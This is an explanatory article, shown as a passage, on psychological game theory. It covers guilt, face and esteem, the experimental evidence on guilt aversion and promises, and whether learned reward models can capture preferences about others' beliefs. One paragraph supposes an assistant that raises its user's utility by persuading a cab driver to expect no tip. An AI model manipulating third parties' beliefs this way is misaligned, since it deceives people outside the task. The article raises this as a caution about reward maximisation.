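# Can learned reward models represent preferences about what other people believe?

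## What are preferences about other people's beliefs, and what does a reward model learn?

People care about what happens, and also about what others expect of them and think of them. Cancelling a dinner feels worse when the host has been looking forward to it. Economists call a preference belief-dependent if its ranking of the same outcomes changes with what someone believes. An outcome here is what happens, such as who gets how much, leaving out anyone's beliefs. Psychological game theory, the branch of economics that models such preferences, dates from a 1989 paper by John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti.

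A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a numerical score to an outcome, a course of action or a text. Developers use the scores to train AI systems to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. If people's preferences depend partly on one another's beliefs but the scores do not, training pushes the system towards something people only partly want.

### A tip that depends on the driver's expectation

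Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A traveller whom they call Tipper takes a cab from a foreign airport. She has M in her wallet, chooses a tip t, and will have no further dealings with the driver. Her material payoff, meaning the money she ends up with, is M − t. But Tipper feels guilty when she lets people down, so her utility, meaning how much she values the result all told, is

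(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

Here τ (tau) is the tip the driver expects, and θ (theta) is the tipper's guilt sensitivity, or how heavily she weighs guilt against her own money. The last term is zero when the tip is at least τ.

Let her carry 20 dollars, set θ at 1.5, and compare a driver who expects 5 dollars with one who expects 10.

| Tip | Her utility if the driver expects 5 | Her utility if the driver expects 10 |
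|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 5 | **15** | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |

Her best tip rises from 5 to 10. Only the driver's belief differs between the two columns, while her wallet, the ride and her character stay the same.

While the tip is below what the driver expects, each additional dollar costs the passenger 1 and reduces her guilt by θ. Above that amount, another dollar still costs 1 but doesn't reduce her guilt. So if θ is greater than 1, she tips exactly what the driver expects, if she has enough money. If θ is less than 1, she tips nothing, whatever the driver expects. A passenger with θ = 0.5 therefore tips the same as one who feels no guilt, even though she feels some.

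The driver's expectation is a first-order belief, a belief about actions, events or personal traits. The tipper cannot see it, so she has to act on a second-order belief, her own belief about his. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect $5 or $10. Each dollar she tips beyond $5 reduces her guilt only if he expects $10. At θ = 1.5, that dollar reduces her expected guilt by 0.75, which is less than the dollar she gives up, so she tips $5. A passenger with θ = 3 would tip $10. The two would tip the same amount if they knew what the driver expected.

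A Tipper who pays the expected amount feels no guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that an emotion can determine who gets what even if it never occurs. A record of the ride would show the 10-dollar tip but not the motive for it.

### Guilt, face and esteem

Tipper's motive is what Battigalli and Dufwenberg call simple guilt, a loss of utility in proportion to how far another person's payoff falls short of what that person expected. It is narrower than ordinary guilt in that it leaves out the urge to make amends, and it does not depend on whether the expectation was reasonable.

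The concept of face comes from sociology. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) observes that in any encounter a person takes a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that conveys a view of the situation and of everyone in it. Face is the public standing the person claims by taking a line, and it depends on what other people believe, namely "the line others assume he has taken". They can withdraw their support, and Goffman describes face as "only on loan" from society. People also protect each other's face. Goffman says street salesmen exploit this by taking a line that will collapse unless the customer buys, so a considerate customer buys to spare the salesman. Anyone inferring the customer's tastes from that purchase would wrongly conclude that the customer wanted the goods.

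The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on Goffman's idea and divided face into two kinds. *'Face' and the person* quotes their definitions: positive face is each person's wish that at least some others find what he wants desirable, and negative face is every competent adult's wish that others not impede his actions. Positive face is plainly about other people's attitudes, while negative face is mostly about whether they interfere, which an ordinary description of events can record. The boundary is blurry because eLanguages' *Social interaction and face* includes expecting respect from others in negative face, and respect is an attitude.

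Lacroix (2023), in *Two phenomena behind the terminology of face*, argues that researchers use the word "face" for two different processes. In one, people think less of someone because of something they observed, as when a woman steps into a lift with toilet paper hanging from her trousers and another passenger seems to notice. In the other, someone conveys an attitude or imposes on another person, as when a sales agent knocks on a stranger's door. The lift example is the clearer case of a loss that depends on beliefs, because the woman would not have lost face if the other passenger hadn't seen the toilet paper.

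Esteem is others' favourable opinion of a person's conduct or qualities. In the simplest case, which Brennan and Pettit (2004) describe in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, an observer sees what an actor does and spontaneously thinks better or worse of the actor, who cares about that attitude. The actor's incentive to earn esteem generally grows with the chance of being observed and with the size and quality of the audience, including how attentive and well regarded the observers are. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, add that esteem is comparative. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after the dog attracts considerable disesteem where nearly every owner does, but less where carelessness is typical. Predicting esteem therefore requires knowing both what the observer saw and what the observer is used to.

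Face and esteem are both image concerns, meaning preferences about what an observer believes about one's actions or character. Tipper's guilt depends instead on how much money the driver expected before she acted, and he need not form any opinion of her. If she drops her tip into a box with everyone else's, so that he can't tell who gave what, she no longer has a reason to impress him, but her guilt is unchanged.

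### Other people's beliefs as ends and as means

A utility function over outcomes can already represent some preferences about other people's opinions. A passenger might tip well because the driver could recognise her next week and refuse the fare. She then values his opinion as a means to future rides, and the utility function covers this if the outcomes it describes extend far enough into the future. In their 2000 paper, Brennan and Pettit allow that being well thought of may be good in itself or useful because it promises good treatment. Their 2004 paper separates esteem from reputation on similar lines. People who witness bad conduct think ill of the offender whether or not they could ever identify the offender again, and Brennan and Pettit hold that this alone can improve behaviour. Encounters between strangers who will not meet again are therefore the natural place to look for a concern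 with others' opinions that doesn't depend on future treatment.

Outside such encounters, people's motives are mixed. Goffman writes that people fear losing face partly because others may take it as a sign that they can show them less consideration in future. He also warns that studying face-saving reveals the code people follow but not why they follow it, since attachment to a self-image, pride, honour and the wish to keep power over others can all produce the same conduct.

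A person's own beliefs can matter to them too. A poker player who expects to win a million dollars, and then sees the opponent draw the one card that prevents it, feels much worse than someone who never expected to win. Self-esteem also depends on a person's own beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a student who goes without sleep before an exam, accepting a bad result to avoid the risk of discovering low ability. Guilt, face and esteem differ from these cases because they involve someone else's beliefs, which neither the person nor an outside learner can observe directly.

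### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to rational choice theory, which represents preferences as "a scalar-valued utility function defined over outcomes". Because people choose inconsistently, machine learning researchers add noise to this model of choice. They commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably.

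With two options this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here r is the score, on a scale that includes β. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. To fit the model, developers take a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and adjust the parameters until the formula gives the choices people actually made the highest probability it can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train an AI system to produce whatever the fitted function scores highly.

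Nothing in the formula fixes what A and B contain. The designer decides that. In an outcome-based reward model the input describes the outcome and leaves out what people believe. (A reward model that scores text is harder to classify, because the text may mention what someone expects.)

Suppose Tipper supplies the comparisons herself, choosing between a tip of 5 and a tip of 10 over many rides. Half the drivers expect 5 and half expect 10, but the designer records only the tips. Under the formula with her utilities and β = 1, she chooses the smaller tip 99 per cent of the time when the driver expects 5 and 8 per cent of the time when the driver expects 10. The pooled figure is about 53 per cent, so the best-fitting scores differ by only 0.14, which amounts to near-indifference, even though she was far from indifferent on every ride. More rides would not help, because the model already fits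 the pooled frequencies exactly. If the designer also records what each driver expects, the same choices and formula give a gap of 5 in favour of the smaller tip when the driver expects 5, and a gap of 2.5 in favour of the larger tip when the driver expects 10.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that aligning an AI system with a person's "rewards" assumes preferences that are static, complete, acontextual and asocial. Tipper's preferences are both contextual and social. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning the system with norms suited to its role instead of with preferences. On its own, Tipper's example supports the milder remedy of including more information in the reward model's input.

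### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent appears to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, learning behaviour from a given reward. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's original statement of the inverse problem. The learner must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances. It may also have a record of what the agent could sense and a model of the environment.

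The standard approach describes each situation and action by a list of features, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and searches for weights that make the observed behaviour optimal. In the taxi example, suppose the two features are the money Tipper keeps and the money the driver gets. With weights a and b, the reward is a(M − t) + bt, which is a straight line in t. The best tip is therefore either nothing or the whole wallet, unless a equals b, in which case every tip is equally good. No weights make 5 dollars the single best tip, let alone 5 with one driver and 10 with another. Adding the driver's shortfall as a third feature, with weight −θ, explains Tipper's behaviour.

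This method already includes beliefs. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat rewards as an agent's desires, and beliefs as the agent's picture of how the world works and what state it is in. These beliefs help the agent choose how to get what it wants. Tipper is an awkward case because her desire is about what someone else believes.

Even with the right features, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré call the first issue the field addressed. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Less trivially, θ = 1.5 and θ = 3 predict identical tips from a passenger who knows what her driver expects. In such cases the preference is not identifiable, meaning that the available data could not single it out from the others that might have produced them.

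### Expressing, learning and pursuing a preference

Whether reward models can represent such preferences therefore involves separate questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether the preference can be expressed, meaning that some function of the model's inputs ranks things as the person does. For Tipper, that depends on whether the inputs include the driver's expectation. The second is whether the preference can be learned from data. Even if some function fits Tipper's preferences exactly, her tips may also be consistent with several other functions, and the driver's expectation may not be recorded anywhere.

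Even an assistant that has Tipper's utility function exactly right perhaps shouldn't maximise it, because it could do so by changing what the driver expects. If he expects 5 dollars, the best she can do is 15. If the assistant first persuades him to expect nothing, she can tip nothing, feel no guilt and finish with 20. People face the same temptation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell a story by Carsten Nielsen and Alexander Sebald in which Ann would like to take an exam the morning after Bob's birthday party. Bob thinks that is the only date, so he doesn't expect her to come. Ann knows there is a later one and has an incentive not to tell him. Expectations can also be unreasonable. If a driver expects everything in the wallet, the formula with θ above 1 has Tipper hand it over, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg suspect that she would find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

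## How can a utility function include what someone else believes?

Game theorists normally define a player's utility as a function u(z), which assigns one number to each complete path of play z. A path includes every move the players make and any moves of chance. A player with this kind of utility need not be selfish, because z determines what everybody gets, and u can be higher when shares are equal or other people gain. But u(z) can't describe Tipper, the cab passenger who feels guilty when she tips less than her driver expects. A 5-dollar tip was worth 15 to her with one driver and 7.5 with another, even though z was the same both times.

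### From outcomes to beliefs

In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti defined psychological games, in which a player's utility depends on both z and the beliefs the player holds before play starts. These include beliefs about what others will do, beliefs about what others believe, and so on without limit. Tipper fits this definition if we replace the driver's expectation with her own estimate of it.

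Economists had long studied games in which players are unsure of one another's abilities or tastes. In an auction, for example, a bidder's beliefs about a rival's budget concern a fact that predates the auction, and the theorist takes those beliefs as given. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, explain that psychological games differ because the beliefs in them are about behaviour, so the theorist has to predict both together. How much passengers tip, for instance, depends on what drivers expect, which in turn depends on how much passengers tip.

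The 1989 version let utility depend only on a player's own beliefs at the start of play, which ruled out several motives that Battigalli and Dufwenberg wanted to include. In one of their examples, Eva is out of work, and her neighbour Fred pays taxes that fund her benefits. Fred judges her talent from how hard she looks for a job, and Eva cares whether he respects her. Her utility therefore depends on Fred's belief, which he forms only after seeing what she does. Their 2009 paper lets utility depend on other people's beliefs and on beliefs that people revise during play.

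It also lets utility depend on what a player plans to do, which matters for disappointment. Suppose a woman can take $70 for certain or toss a coin for $200 or nothing, and each dollar she gets below what she expected hurts as much as losing a dollar. If she plans to take the $70, she expects $70. Switching to the coin would be worth 100 − 35 = 65, which is less than 70, so she sticks to her plan. If she plans to toss the coin, she expects $100 on average. The toss is then worth 100 − 50 = 50 and switching to the safe money is worth 70 − 30 = 40, so she sticks to that plan too. With ordinary utility, both plans could be best only if she were indifferent between them.

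Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, later trimmed the framework to what most applications need. Player i's utility becomes

u_i(z, α₁, α₂, …, αₙ)

where αⱼ (alpha) stands for player j's first-order beliefs. These cover the moves that everyone will make, including j's own plan, and j updates them as play goes on. Where it matters they also cover personal traits. If none of the alphas makes any difference to i, the function reduces to u_i(z).

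### Choosing without knowing the other person's belief

Any player whose utility depends on someone else's belief has to act on a second-order belief, which is a guess about that belief, as Tipper did when she guessed what her driver expected. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Bob has $4 and either takes it all or splits it evenly with Ann, who has no move. Let a be the probability that Ann assigns to his sharing, so that she expects 2a dollars. If Bob shares, his utility is 2. If he takes everything, it is 4 − 2θa, where θ is his guilt sensitivity. If b is his estimate of a, he shares when θb is at least 1.

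Early models of guilt put b directly into Bob's utility instead of a. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that he makes the same choices either way. But he can be wrong only if his utility contains a. Suppose θ is 2 and Ann is 90 per cent sure that he will share, but Bob thinks she puts the chance at 40 per cent. He takes the money, because θb is only 0.8. If his utility contains a, that was a mistake, since he ends up with 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 when sharing would have given him 2. If it contains b, he ends up with 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and has no regret. His choices alone can't show whether he minds letting Ann down, in which case he would want to know what she really expected, or minds only the feeling of guilt, in which case he would rather not know.

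### Guilt in the trust game

Guilt has more interesting effects when the other person has a move too. In the trust game, one player (the truster) either stays out or trusts the other player (the trustee), who then grabs the money or shares it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use these payoffs:

| Truster | Trustee | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | no move | 5 | 5 |
| Trusts | Grabs | 0 | 14 |
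| Trusts | Shares | 10 | 10 |

If both care only about money, the trustee would grab. The truster foresees this and stays out, so each gets 5 when each could have had 10.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, defined simple guilt so that it applies to any game of this kind. Let e be the payoff that the truster expected before play began. If the trustee grabs, she gets nothing, so he lets her down by the whole of e and his utility is 14 − θe. If he shares, she gets 10, which is the most she could have expected, and he feels no guilt. He therefore shares if

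10 > 14 − θe, that is, if θe > 4.

However large θ is, he will grab if e is close enough to zero. But a sensible truster who wants money won't trust him with e that low. She could have had 5 by staying out, so she trusts him only if she expects at least 5, which means she thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to share. The trustee can work this out when he sees her trust him, and with e at 5 or more, any θ above 0.8 makes him share. The truster can work that out too, so she trusts him and expects the full 10. Her higher expectation increases the guilt he would feel from grabbing. At θ = 1, grabbing is worth 9 to him if she expected 5, but only 4 if she expected 10.

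In the trust game, Ann's move is evidence about her beliefs. When Bob divides the $4, Ann makes no choice from which he could infer what she expects. The argument needs the trustee's updated belief about e, so the 1989 framework could not express it.

This argument requires the truster to know that θ is above 0.8, though, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg call it "clearly farfetched" to assume that players know one another's sensitivities. They suggest treating θ as random. Suppose that 40 per cent of trustees have a θ above 0.8 and the rest feel no guilt. Trusting a stranger then brings in 4 on average, so the truster stays out, even though the guilt-prone trustees would have shared with her.

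Her expectation also depends on her own plan. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) consider a truster who can destroy her winnings after the trustee has shared. If she plans to do this, she expects to end up with nothing, however much she trusts him, so he can't let her down by grabbing.

### How a promise can sustain itself

A trustee whose θ is 0.5 shares only if e is above 8. Suppose the truster thinks he is 60 per cent likely to share, and he knows she thinks so. She expects 6, so she trusts him. Grabbing is then worth 14 − (0.5 × 6) = 11 to him, and he grabs.

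Suppose he promises to share before they play, she believes him, and he knows she does. Her expectation rises to 10, which lowers the value of grabbing to 14 − 5 = 9. He keeps the promise, so she was right to believe it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg credit this explanation of why talk can build trust to Dufwenberg's earlier work with Gary Charness.

With these payoffs, the promise makes a difference only if the trustee's θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4, grabbing is worth more than 10 to him even when the truster is certain that he will share, so his promise is empty. Above 0.8, he already shares, for the reasons given earlier. In between, either trust or distrust can be self-confirming, and a promise can move the players from distrust to trust. The promise works only if the truster believes it, which the theory of guilt does not guarantee.

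His promise matters only because it raises what she expects, so breaking his word does not in itself lower his utility. If a friend had told her, wrongly but convincingly, that he always shares, and he knew she had heard this, he would be just as reluctant to grab.

### Why reciprocity predicts the opposite

People who repay kindness with kindness also have belief-dependent preferences, because the kindness of an act depends on what the person doing it expected to result. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model, the truster's kindness is the payoff she thinks she is giving the trustee, minus the midpoint between the least and the most she could have given him. If she is certain he will share, she expects him to get 10 if she trusts him and 5 if she stays out. The midpoint is 7.5, so her kindness is 2.5. If she thinks he is equally likely to share or grab, she expects him to get 12 if she trusts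 him, and her kindness rises to 3.5. The trustee's utility is his own payoff plus a weight times her kindness times his own kindness, which by the same measure is 5 if he shares and −5 if he grabs. With a weight of 0.13, he shares with the truster who had doubts (12.3 against 11.7) and grabs from the one who was certain (12.4 against 11.6). The guilt-prone trustee with θ = 0.5 does the reverse, grabbing from the doubtful truster and sharing with the certain one. An observer could tell which motive was at work by seeing how a trustee's choice varied with what he thought the truster expected, but not from the mere fact that he shared.

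### Unreasonable expectations

Battigalli and Dufwenberg say their model of simple guilt doesn't test whether expectations are reasonable because they wanted to keep it simple. The omission does little harm in the trust game, where the truster risks 5 of her own and can hope for no more than an equal split. It matters more in Tipper, where the driver risks nothing by expecting too much.

The mildest amendment is to cap e at r, the most that anyone could reasonably expect. A driver who expects the whole wallet would then get r, just like a driver who expects r. If people resent greedy expectations, that is still too generous, and θ would have to shrink as the expectation grows, perhaps to below zero. *Facing expectations*, an experimental paper on giving, supports at least the cap. It concludes that many people will fulfil a partner's expectation provided it expresses "a reasonable hope".

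Either amendment requires a standard of reasonableness, and what people usually do is an obvious candidate. Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021), in *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, build a model in which people want both to meet others' expectations and to act as others in their position do. They show that observing behaviour is not enough to separate the two motives if the person choosing learns only the recipient's expectation or only the norm. For example, a passenger who hears either that the driver expects a $5 tip or that $5 is usual will suspect that the other is also true.

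Expectations can also be too low. A driver who recognises a notorious miser expects no tip, so simple guilt gives the miser no reason to leave one, even though the driver may think he should. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model, which Dufwenberg built with Giovanna d'Adda and others, where people dislike departing from what others think is right, especially if the others agree. To include this motive, the framework set out above would need beliefs about what people should do, in addition to beliefs about what they will do and what they are like.

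Simple guilt counts shortfalls and ignores windfalls, so even a reasonable expectation can have odd effects. In an example from the 2007 paper, Ann chooses for Bob between a safe $5 and an even chance of $12 or nothing. She gains nothing either way. Suppose Bob expects her to take the gamble, which is worth $6 on average. If she does, half the time he gets nothing, which is $6 less than he expected, so his average shortfall is $3. If she plays safe, his shortfall is $1. Battigalli and Dufwenberg conclude that any guilt makes her play safe, though Bob does worse on average. Someone who cared about his income rather than his disappointment would gamble.

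### Guilt from blame

In *Guilt in Games*, a trustee with simple guilt dislikes letting the truster down even if she never finds out. The paper also defines guilt from blame, which depends on what the truster concludes about him.

With guilt from blame, Bob's utility is his own payoff minus θ times how much Ann blames him for letting her down. She is let down if she gets less than she expected, and her blame concerns only the part of this shortfall that Bob could have prevented. When he chose, he had some expectation of how large that part would be, which depended on what he thought she expected. After the game, Ann uses what she has observed to estimate his expectation, and that estimate is her blame. It is a third-order belief because it is about Bob's belief about her belief. Bob can't observe it, so he needs a fourth-order belief to choose. Guilt from blame is therefore one of the few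 motives that don't fit the simplified 2019 framework.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use an example of theft to show that the two kinds of guilt can lead to different behavior. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob simultaneously decide whether to steal it. A lone thief gets $2, two thieves get $1 each, and Cleo ends up with nothing in both cases. Suppose θ is 1.5 for both Ann and Bob, and everyone expects them to leave the money alone. Under simple guilt, a thief would gain 2 and let Cleo down by 2, for a utility of 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, so neither steals. Under guilt from blame, a thief's guilt depends on how strongly Cleo suspects them, and she sees only that she has no money. She thinks it far more likely that one of them stole than that both did, so she can't be more than 50 per cent sure of both Ann's guilt and Bob's. At least one of them could therefore steal and attract blame of no more than 1. That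 person's utility from stealing is at least 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, so they would steal.

Bad luck can hide a selfish choice as well as an accomplice can. Battigalli and Dufwenberg alter the trust game so that when the trustee shares, the truster gets 12 five times out of six and nothing the sixth time, which keeps her average at 10. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he grabbed. If she is certain that he will share, she will attribute a payoff of zero to bad luck, so a trustee who cares only about blame can grab without being blamed, whatever his θ. A trustee with simple guilt still shares if his θ is above 0.48, compared with 0.4 without the element of luck. If the truster always learns what the trustee did, the blame-averse trustee again has a reason to share.

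Telling her happens after the last decision and doesn't change the available moves or anyone's money. In ordinary game theory, such information never affects what players do, so theorists usually don't specify it. But it can determine what a person who cares about blame chooses to do.

### Caring about an observer's estimate of one's character

Blame concerns a particular choice. People also care about what their choices reveal about them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a general utility for this concern, which in words is

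own payoff + m × (good deeds − bad deeds) + w × (observer's estimate of m)

Here m is how much the person cares about doing good for its own sake, and w is how much she cares about appearing to care. The observer can't see m and has to infer it from what she does. If she is concerned with how her deeds look rather than her character, the last term becomes w times the difference between the probabilities that the observer assigns to a good deed and to a bad one. Dufwenberg's model of people who privately roll a die and report the result is of this kind.

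The person's choice can improve the observer's estimate, whereas the expectation in simple guilt is already fixed when the person chooses.

For example, suppose m is 5 for half of a population and 1 for the other half, w is 1 for everyone, and people can make a $4 gift to charity, which counts as one good deed. If the gift is anonymous, observers estimate everyone's m at the average, 3, and giving is worth m − 4, so only those with m = 5 give.

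If observers can see who gives and assume that only people with m = 5 do, giving raises their estimate of a person's m from 1 to 5. For someone with m = 1, the gift is then worth −4 + 1 + 5 = 2, against 1 for keeping the money, so she gives too. But if everyone gives, observers learn nothing from a gift and their estimate falls back to 3. Her gift is then worth 0, and she would do better to keep the money. Observers' estimates match people's behaviour if a third of the people with m = 1 give. Three-quarters of givers then have m = 5, observers estimate a giver's m at 4, and the people with m = 1 are indifferent between giving and not giving. The esteem a gift earns therefore depends on who else gives, not on w alone.

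People sometimes want observers to think they are average, or to see them accurately, rather than to think as highly of them as possible. Battigalli and Dufwenberg discuss a model by Douglas Bernheim in which people differ in how bright they like their clothes and want others to think their taste is average. If observers take anyone who dresses differently for an extremist, everybody may wear the same colour. If observers later find out each person's real taste, dressing alike achieves nothing, so everybody wears what they like. In a model by Claudia Hupkau and François Maniquet, people are hurt by the gap between what they are like and what others take them to be. Some therefore go without a service that would help them, because asking for it would give others the wrong idea of them.

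## Do people act on what others expect of them?

The simple guilt model predicts that the more a trustee thinks the truster expects of him, the more likely he is to share. To test this, experimenters must measure or change this second-order belief, and most of the disagreement in this literature is about how to do that.

### Asking people what they think others expect

Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game*, ran an early test. The first player, like someone who finds a wallet, could take x Dutch guilders and leave the second player with nothing, or leave the money and let the second player divide 20 guilders between them. In the working-paper version, x was 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16, and second players handed back about 6 guilders on average.

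Second players gave more when they thought the first player expected more, as the guilt theory predicts. But they did not give more when x, the amount the first player gave up, was higher. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a first player who gives up 16 guilders ought to expect at least 16 back, and second players could have inferred that from x. The inference would often have been wrong, though, since many first players left the money while expecting to get back less than x.

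*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the idea in the version of the trust game in which bad luck can hide a selfish choice. In California, 230 pairs of participants each played the game once, in one of five variants. After everyone had chosen, trusters guessed what percentage of trustees had shared, and trustees guessed the average guess of the trusters who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points of the correct answer earned $5.

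| Version of the game | Average guess of trustees who shared | Average guess of trustees who grabbed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each for staying out, no messages | 54 | 40 |
| $5 each, trustee can write to truster | 73 | 45 |
| $5 each, truster can write to trustee | 70 | 50 |
| $7 each for staying out, no messages | 69 | 42 |
| $7 each, trustee can write to truster | 67 | 37 |

All five differences are statistically significant.

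Messages from trustees raised the rate of sharing from 44 to 67 per cent when staying out paid $5, and from 25 to 49 per cent when it paid $7. Messages from trusters had no effect. Most of the increase came from promises. Of the 48 trustees who promised to share, 38 did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who could have promised but didn't.

Under simple guilt, a promise works by raising expectations. Yet trustees who promised guessed only 8 points higher than the others (63 against 55). In a regression that Charness and Dufwenberg ran on two of the five versions, a difference of that size goes with roughly 9 points more sharing, but the actual gap in sharing was 47 points. The comparison is rough. Trustees were guessing about trusters in general, so their answers may not capture what they thought the one who had read their promise expected, and people who already meant to share may have been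 more willing to promise. Still, much of the gap could have a simpler explanation, which is that people dislike breaking their word.

Charness and Dufwenberg argued against that explanation. Once they held trustees' guesses constant, trustees who could send messages shared no more often than trustees who could only receive them. But this argument works only if the guesses influenced the choices.

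### Do expectations drive choices, or choices drive guesses?

A trustee's choice could instead have shaped his guess about what the truster expects. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others think and act like oneself the false consensus effect. A trustee who has decided to share may suppose that most trustees share and that trusters know it, so he reports a high guess. Trustees who care nothing about the truster's expectations could therefore produce every row of the table. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule this out.

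*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) avoided the problem by telling people what their partners really expected. The first experiment was a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. In Stockholm, 84 students each divided 120 Swedish kronor. Beforehand, the recipients guessed how much dictators would give on average, and the best guess won 100 kronor. Each dictator read the recipient's guess before deciding. The experimenters did not tell recipients that anybody would see their guesses, because a recipient who knew might exaggerate. They told the dictators that the recipients didn't know, so the dictators had reason to believe the guesses were honest.

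In the dictator game, recipients expected 32 per cent of the money on average and got 24 per cent. The correlation between what a recipient expected and what the dictator gave was −0.075. The correlation was 0.085 in a trust game with 88 pairs in Norway, and −0.071 in a close copy of Charness and Dufwenberg's game with 44 pairs. None of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero. In the copied game, trustees who shared had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, while those who did not had seen an average guess of 46 per cent. In the published version, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) conclude that guilt aversion is "smaller than previously thought".

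Each of these experiments is fairly small. Pooling the three correlations gives about −0.01, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.14, which excludes a strong average effect but not a weak one.

The secrecy also weakens this design. The dictator reads a stranger's private guess, which she never meant him to see and which he did nothing to bring about. He may feel no obligation to live up to it, even if he would feel guilty about disappointing someone whose hopes he had raised. He may also infer other things from the guess, such as that she is greedy or how much people in his position usually give.

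### Keeping a promise or meeting an expectation

Promises raise expectations, but people may keep them because they gave their word, not because they want to meet those expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated these motives by giving some trustees a new partner after players had exchanged messages. The trustee knew about the switch and could see what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about it, and so expected as much as if nothing had changed.

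Vanberg's trustees were more willing to keep their own promises than to meet the expectations that another player's promise had created in a new partner. Simple guilt predicts that they would be equally reluctant to disappoint their partner in both cases, so the result suggests that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

Vanberg's players, however, could write back and forth, while Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees sent a single message. Two people who exchange promises have more or less made an agreement, and they may feel more bound by it than by a one-sided statement of intent.

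In 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer instead varied what people who had received a promise could expect. Stringhi (2024), in *Guilt and Fairness*, reports that the promisors were averse to disappointing those expectations. Ederer and Stremitzer explain this by conditional guilt aversion, in which people feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations when they have made that person a promise. That would also fit Vanberg's result, since a trustee with a new partner has promised that partner nothing.

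Neither experiment varied both promises and expectations independently of what the players wanted to do. Giovanni Di Bartolomeo, Martin Dufwenberg and two colleagues did so in 2019, and their results supported the view that people keep promises because they are committed to their word. According to Stringhi, a 2023 experiment by Di Bartolomeo and colleagues instead supported the view that people keep promises because of what others expect. The dispute remains open, although nobody in it doubts that promises change behaviour.

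### Why an average can hide the effect

Correlations near zero, like those of Ellingsen and colleagues, could also arise if people respond to expectations in opposite ways. *Guilt, Inequity, and Gender in a Dictator Game* (Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) notes that Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner found this in dictator games in 2015. Some dictators gave more when the recipient expected more, and others gave less. A dictator might give less without being mean, because someone who enjoys giving a pleasant surprise can do it most easily when the recipient expects little. If half of all dictators gave one krona more for each extra krona expected and the other half gave one krona less, the average response would be zero even though every dictator responded.

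Reciprocity could have the same effect in the trust game, where it predicts the opposite of guilt aversion. *Disclosure of belief-dependent preferences in a trust game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows for both motives in each trustee.

The same person may also respond differently to modest and excessive expectations. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites three papers that report a hump-shaped relationship: Khalmetski (2016), Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017), and Danilov and colleagues' paper on norms. Dictators shared more when they thought the recipient expected a moderate amount than when they thought she expected very little or very much. This supports amending the simple guilt model so that unreasonable expectations count for less.

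The near-zero correlation in the Stockholm study doesn't seem to come from a hump-shaped relationship, whose rising and falling parts could offset each other. When Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six recipients who expected more than half the money, the correlation moved only from −0.075 to −0.008.

### Whose expectations count?

Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval's own experiment tested whether people feel guilty only towards those who stand to lose. It had three players, A, B and C, who began with 170, 100 and 30 tokens. A could hand B 25 tokens, which came from A's own money in some versions and from C's in others. B then either kept 20 and passed on 5, or passed on all 25. Whatever he passed on doubled in value and went to A or to C, depending on the version. In one version, A supplied the money and stood to get it back, while C was a bystander. In another, C supplied the money and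 stood to get it back, and A had nothing at stake. Some participants playing B could base their choices on how strongly A expected them to pass the money on, and others on how strongly C did.

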